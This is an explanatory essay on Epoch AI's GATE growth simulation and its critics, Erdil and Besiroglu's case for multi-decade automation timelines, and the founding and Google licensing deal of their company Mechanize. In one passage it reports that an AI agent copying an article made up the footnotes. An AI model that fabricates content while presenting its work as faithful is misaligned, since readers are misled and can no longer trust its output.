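Erdil and Besiroglu had already examined how AI might affect the economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where "explosive" means growth of more than 30% a year. Their main argument is that a slowly growing workforce holds an economy back, because it can reinvest its output in machines and buildings but cannot buy more people. If AI could do people's work, the economy could buy more labour too. Potlogea and Ho summarise the next step in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). If doubling all inputs more than doubles output, growth would then speed up by itself. Even without that effect, AI labour might multiply fast enough to make growth explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible but did not think high confidence was justified.

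Epoch built this idea into a simulation called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which it released in March 2025. Erdil started the project and wrote the early prototype. In the simulation, investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. The equations below come from the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), with some symbols changed for clarity.

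**Investment buys compute.**

Change in Q per year = I × H − 0.3 × Q

Q is the stock of computing hardware, measured by the FLOP it can perform in a year. I is yearly investment in new hardware, minus the extra cost of expanding quickly. H is how much computing capacity a dollar buys. Each year, 30% of the stock wears out. Effective compute is Q × S, where S is the efficiency of algorithms, set to 1 at the start of 2025. An increase in S improves every existing chip, while an increase in H affects only new purchases.

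Research raises both H and S, with diminishing returns. For algorithms:

Growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant chosen to match the current rate of progress. With λ at 0.14, doubling spending makes progress only about 10% faster. With φ at 0.32, progress slows by about 20% each time efficiency doubles.

**Compute automates tasks.**

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

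f is the share of all work tasks that AI can do, and X is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance explained below. The share stays at 10% until X reaches X₀, about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP by default. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, up to 100% at X₁, which is 10³⁶·⁵. That last figure comes from Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, so GATE inherits the uncertainty that the Direct Approach was meant to avoid.

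The allowance is included because a model can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. By default, running it up to 100,000 times longer counts as about 300 times more training. Full automation therefore needs a training run of about 10³⁴ effective FLOP.

This lets readers connect GATE to the 2024 study. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, after algorithms have doubled in efficiency every year for five years, would count as about 6 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and the allowance raises that to 2 × 10³³. On the default curve, the model could do about half of all tasks. But GATE's users can set the requirement for full automation anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. With the other defaults unchanged, the same model could do every task at the low end and less than a fifth of tasks at the high end, so it is hard to predict how much work a training run will automate from its size alone.

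**Automation raises output.**

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, and A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds fixed. W is the total contribution of labour, and n is the number of workers on a task. On tasks that AI can do, n includes "digital workers". Their number is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the amount needed to replace one person. Replacing one person on the hardest tasks takes about 33 H100s running at full speed with 2025 algorithms.

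The constant ρ, −0.65 by default, determines how much the tasks still done by humans limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of tasks and capital stays the same. Output rises by 50% if displaced workers stay idle and nearly doubles if they all move to the remaining tasks. With ρ at −5, the lowest value in GATE's range, the gain with idle workers is about 5%.

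In the model, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize well-being over time. The planner knows the automation curve in advance, and workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so having AI do that work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. Expanding chip production quickly is also very expensive, so the planner starts early and spreads the work over many years. As a result, it spends heavily long before the investment produces much.

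### The results, and the world in 2025 and 2026

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, the default planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI. Potlogea and Ho later put the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. In the model, world growth reaches 23% in 2027. It can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70%.

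Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They also ran a milder version in which companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors give a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. In this version, growth still reaches 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

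Actual investment has been far lower. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and would spend $725 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is about one sixtieth of the planner's $25 trillion, even though it includes some spending unrelated to AI. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate, and would have to grow nearly eight times as fast in 2027 to match the default run.

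The low growth does not refute the part of GATE that links automation to output, since nobody made the investment that its growth depends on. The mismatch is in GATE's planner, which invests far more than real investors do. Uncertainty explains some of the gap, but adding it along with the research change only lowers the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may have noticed something the model leaves out. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence seems weak, because the model gives the planner certainty that full automation will come once there is enough compute, and real investors don't have that certainty.

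### Objections

Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that societies could adapt in two years, citing housing, politics and clinical trials. Benzell pointed out that the average would have to include people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. GATE does not treat physical work separately, and its digital workers need no robots. It also leaves out laws that might keep humans in certain jobs, such as judge. Epoch AI tells users that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers.

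The economists Benzell and Fradkin also wanted a better justification for the automation curve, which they thought mattered more than the detailed treatment of chips. Benzell did not know where the initial 10% came from. The paper gives reasons based on past spending on chips and a study of automation between 1987 and 2017, but neither shows how quickly the automated share should rise with more compute. Both economists trusted the model least near full automation. Epoch warns that the software can fail to find the planner's best choices for some settings, and advises users to change the inputs slightly when a result looks strange.

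Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but questioned the fixed value of ρ. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and machines could change during the period GATE simulates. Golub thought many of the model's general conclusions might not hold if that happened. People might also find new kinds of work, which GATE does not allow for. Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter values of ρ usually still produced rapid growth, but they kept ρ constant throughout each run, so this does not answer Golub's point.

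More broadly, they reply that GATE's omissions could make its growth forecasts too low as well as too high. GATE leaves out progress in other technologies, which AI might speed up, and cannot represent a software-only singularity unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates. They add that anyone who keeps adding obstacles until growth looks normal is choosing the answer in advance. This is a reasonable defence against economists who are certain that AI will have little effect, but it does not help to date the acceleration, because construction, robots and adoption all take time, and GATE accounts for little or none of this. In its essay on construction times, Epoch acknowledged that such delays would moderate the economic effects GATE predicts.

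## Erdil and Besiroglu's case for longer timelines, and the founding of Mechanize

Erdil started the GATE project, whose model shows automation coming quickly if the world pays for it, but he did not expect it to come quickly himself. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, down from 40 years in 2023, with roughly a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. Epoch published the essay on 26 April 2025, although Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues there expected automation much sooner.

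### Revenue

People who expect automation soon often argue that AI has advanced so much in five years that little can be left to do. Erdil asked which measure of progress they were extrapolating. No benchmark tracks the ability to do remote jobs, and extrapolating from workers' share of US income would put automation a century or more away. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the company reports every quarter and sells chips to technology companies of all kinds as well as to AI labs.

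He then set a threshold for Nvidia's revenue, based on the wages paid for jobs that people can do from home. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. Most countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

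Erdil doubted that it would. Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was falling. He also pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom crash. If revenue kept growing by a constant amount, automation would be centuries away, which he considered far too pessimistic. He chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

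Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter to January 2025, the latest figure Erdil could have used. That is an annual rate of $157 billion. In November 2026 the company reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, an annual rate of $463 billion. The table extends each path from the earlier figure, assuming that growth on the slowing path starts at the same rate as on the constant path and falls smoothly.

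| Path | Annualized revenue by late 2026 | Time from early 2025 to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $297 billion | About 250 years |
| Slowing growth | $370–400 billion | 31–36 years |
| Constant growth | $450–530 billion | 7–8 years |
| Actual | $463 billion | |

Nvidia's revenue has so far followed the lower edge of the constant-growth path, and it doubled in the latest year. This is strong evidence against the straight line but weaker evidence against the slowing path, which has not yet had time to fall far below constant growth. Erdil's forecast was also about the following eight years or more. Nvidia's biggest customers are spending nearly all the cash their operations bring in, so its sales partly reflect what they hope AI will earn.

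The revenue threshold is less certain than the growth trend, because it assumes that AI's suppliers will collect about as much as the workers did. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and revenue that doubles every year would reach it more than three years sooner. Erdil thought the first AI able to do all remote work would be no cheaper than people, so his revenue argument depends partly on his argument about computing power.

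### AI research

Many forecasts of automation within a few years rely on a software-only singularity and assume that AI will learn to do AI research before it can do most other jobs. Erdil thought such a singularity unlikely. He argued that a researcher's job involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Progress also depends on experiments, which need chips and data as well as ideas. If half the time on a project goes to thinking and programming and half to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace.

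AI might get around this by reducing the compute that experiments need. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel suggested that better algorithms would let a lab run both more AI researchers and more experiments on the same chips. Erdil's essay partly answers this by arguing that many important innovations seem to work only at large scale, so small trials would not reveal them.

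Besiroglu gave Patel some indirect evidence that computing power drives better algorithms. In traditional software, efficiency has improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as hardware. In AI, it sped up when researchers began using much more compute. Most big innovations also come from labs with many chips. Patel was unconvinced, because two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. He also cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third as much progress. Erdil replied that one researcher who loses chips still benefits from everyone else's discoveries, so the survey is weak evidence about an industry-wide shortage. Nobody has tested such a shortage, and Besiroglu wanted labs to publish what they had learned from giving their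 own teams different amounts of compute.

Erdil did not think his arguments were very strong either. If they failed, he thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not. Overall, he gave a 10% chance that in the next decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips at most doubled.

METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is well short of a tenfold speedup. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. This unevenness fits Erdil's view of the job, but the doubling in seven months suggests that the agents' weaknesses may be temporary.

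Other forecasters have moved away from Erdil's longer timelines. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from the roughly 15% its author previously expected. The progress it describes is mainly in software tasks whose results are easy to check, while Erdil's doubts concern the rest of the job. But Erdil has also moved toward shorter timelines. In November 2026, Patel reported that Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. That is about twice the probability in his earlier forecast, over a period about a fifth as long, although the two forecasts define the event differently.

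### Inference compute

Erdil's remaining argument was that the world would need far more chips to run AI workers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He explained this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient at seeing and moving but almost none to make them efficient at long division. AI's advantage in speed and cost should therefore shrink as it takes on skills that evolved earlier.

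He concluded that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. His rough milestone was the point at which all AI chips together have more computing power than all human brains. If chip prices keep falling as they have, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ FLOP per second. He put a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so eight billion people would have 8 × 10²⁴, about a tenth of what the chips would have.

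An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on Erdil's estimate one chip equals one brain. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If that stock keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it will pass eight billion H100-equivalents around 2033 and reach Erdil's 10²⁶ operations a second around 2036, well before 2045. But chips get cheaper far more slowly than that, so spending would have to climb within a decade to something like the $10 trillion a year that Erdil called enormous, or more.

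The milestone's date could easily be off by several years. Erdil counted every brain on Earth, although his reasoning applies only to people who do remote work. If remote workers are a tenth of the total, the date comes nearly three years sooner. GATE assumes that replacing one person on the hardest tasks takes about 33 H100s. Using that figure for every brain would add about four years.

Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, disputed the use of Moravec's paradox. He argued that a person uses the same brain for chess and walking, so the difference between the two must lie in how efficient the brain's methods are, not in how much computing power it has. If so, better algorithms could close the gap without more chips. Erdil agreed that AI workers have some advantages over people, since a company can train a model once, run as many copies as it has chips for, and use them to replace its most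 productive staff first. He expected these advantages to matter most after much of the economy had already been automated.

As evidence that they had mattered little so far, Erdil estimated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out. At that rate, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would have to earn $150 billion a year. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year that May, so industry revenue had clearly grown a great deal, but so had the number of chips. These figures show no sign of the sudden jump in earnings per chip that would count against his view.

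### Jobs, dates and growth

Besiroglu argued from the history of AI. He told Patel that the computing power used for training had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over ten years, and that roughly every three of those had brought one big new ability, first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning in mathematics and code. AI still lacked several others, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting on its own and understanding images and sound as people do. He thought only three or four more orders of magnitude were left before data centres took up a substantial share of world output, enough for about one more ability at the old rate. Mowshowitz replied that better methods were already delivering new abilities without so much extra compute. The count of three past abilities also depends heavily on what counts as an ability.

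Both men thought that others underestimated how much a job involves. Erdil's example was travel agents, who spend only a small part of their time booking flights, so an AI that can book flights has not replaced them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar point with better evidence. By then, AI had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet its effect on the economy was still small. The essay attributes this gap to benchmarks' need for quick, automatic grading, which favours tidy tasks. Its author, who works at Epoch, instead tried to hand three pieces of real work to AI agents.

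One task was to rebuild GATE's interactive web page. The agent's version worked as a website, but its economic results were wrong. The author gave a 50% chance that an AI would succeed on the first try by late 2027. Another task was to write an article from supplied data. An AI's attempt was so poor, even after about forty comments, that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier. The author gave a 50% chance of success by late 2028 or early 2029. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a dull job that takes about two hours. One agent copied most of the text but made up the footnotes. The author gave a 50% chance of success by mid-2028.

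The author expected to keep the job for some years after AI could do all three tasks, because the work would shift to whatever AI still did badly. These are one person's guesses about their own work, and the first may be too cautious. The author assumed that AI would manage software tasks of about a day by December 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February 2026. Even while expecting rapid progress on every task, this Epoch researcher put the loss of the job around the early 2030s, well before Erdil's 2045.

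Erdil gave Patel that date for AI able to do "literally everything" that people do remotely. Besiroglu's date was about five years or 20% sooner, around 2040. He said he would revise his views substantially if AI could finish a newly released computer game that it had never seen, or if OpenAI's yearly revenue reached $500 billion, though $100 billion would not change them much. According to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, which summarises a New York Times interview, the founders thought automating all labour, including physical work, could take 10 to 30 years.

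Patel's summary gives 2040 as Erdil's latest median for "full automation" but does not define the term. If it includes physical work, Erdil has moved his dates more than five years earlier since the essay. Besiroglu's last dated forecast is the one from April 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a tracker from April 2026, lists him as one of the few forecasters whose dates moved later between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

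Both men expected automation to be slow, but they still expected explosive growth once AI could do most work. Erdil contrasted this growth with China's boom, in which factories and equipment multiplied but the workforce did not. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". More power was part of it, but so were changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Erdil's example was Edison, who needed a filament that lasted and then had to build power stations because homes had no electricity. On this view, AI has to spread beyond data centres and through the whole economy before growth takes off.

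Patel has come to disagree about that last step. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that today's models learn too poorly to automate white-collar work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will improve itself. So one can accept much of what Erdil and Besiroglu said about jobs and still reject their dates.

### Mechanize

Patel was an investor in Mechanize, the company that Erdil and Besiroglu founded with Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher. Other backers included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean of Google. The founders announced Mechanize in April 2025, about a week before Erdil's essay appeared. They aimed to fully automate the economy "as soon as possible" and called the market "absurdly large" because employers pay about $18 trillion a year in wages in the US and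 about $60 trillion worldwide. The worldwide figure is three times the $20 trillion in Erdil's essay because it covers all work, including physical work.

Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI labs. A lab puts its model into one and gives it a job, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. Software grades the result, and the lab uses the grade as the reward in reinforcement learning. Mechanize does not train models itself. It started with software engineering. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that models already beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks but still needed close supervision.

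The founders' forecast of a 20-year wait and their plan to shorten it rest on the same diagnosis. They thought models were unreliable, lost track of long tasks and could not act well on their own, partly because good training data for those skills did not exist. If that is the obstacle, a company can make money by supplying the data. They also expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Erdil held his long timelines before the company existed, so he can't have adopted them to justify it.

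The reaction was hostile. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Mowshowitz collected other responses. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the founders had no plan for people gradually losing influence as machines took over their work. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, complained that people kept finding ways to measure dangerous abilities and then using those methods to speed up AI. Besiroglu disputed that the founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community, and Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said they had never seemed opposed to faster progress.

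Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks, defended the company, arguing that automating particular tasks was safer than racing to general superintelligence. Ngo answered that the announcement promised AI that could handle long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change priorities, which is about as general as a product can be. Ngo was right about the announcement's wording. Mowshowitz thought the plan could make sense if superintelligence was 20 years off, but that if it was close, the company would shorten the time left to prepare. The founders' timelines therefore matter to the ethical argument too, and Erdil's have since become shorter.

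Besiroglu also defended the effect on workers, saying that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in the roles AI could not fill. Even if wages fell, he said, people would still have rents, dividends and government support. The wage argument holds only while such roles exist, and the company's stated aim is to eliminate them. The other sources of income help people who own property or live in a country with generous benefits.

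Some critics also criticized Epoch itself, and one wrote that its research had evidently been contributing to the development of more powerful AI. Dyos got no immediate comment from Epoch. Erdil and Besiroglu stayed at Epoch for about another month after announcing Mechanize, so Epoch published Erdil's essay while he had a financial interest in its subject. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the numbers were slanted, and anyone can check the essay's main inputs, such as Nvidia's revenue and the share of jobs that can be done from home.

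Mechanize has stayed with software so far. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, a test in which an AI agent has 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance handheld games console. According to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), it had raised $9.1 million the month before at a valuation of $500 million. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* that by August Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million for each of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees. Under the terms then planned, Mechanize would keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive licence to it and hire some of the staff. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August.
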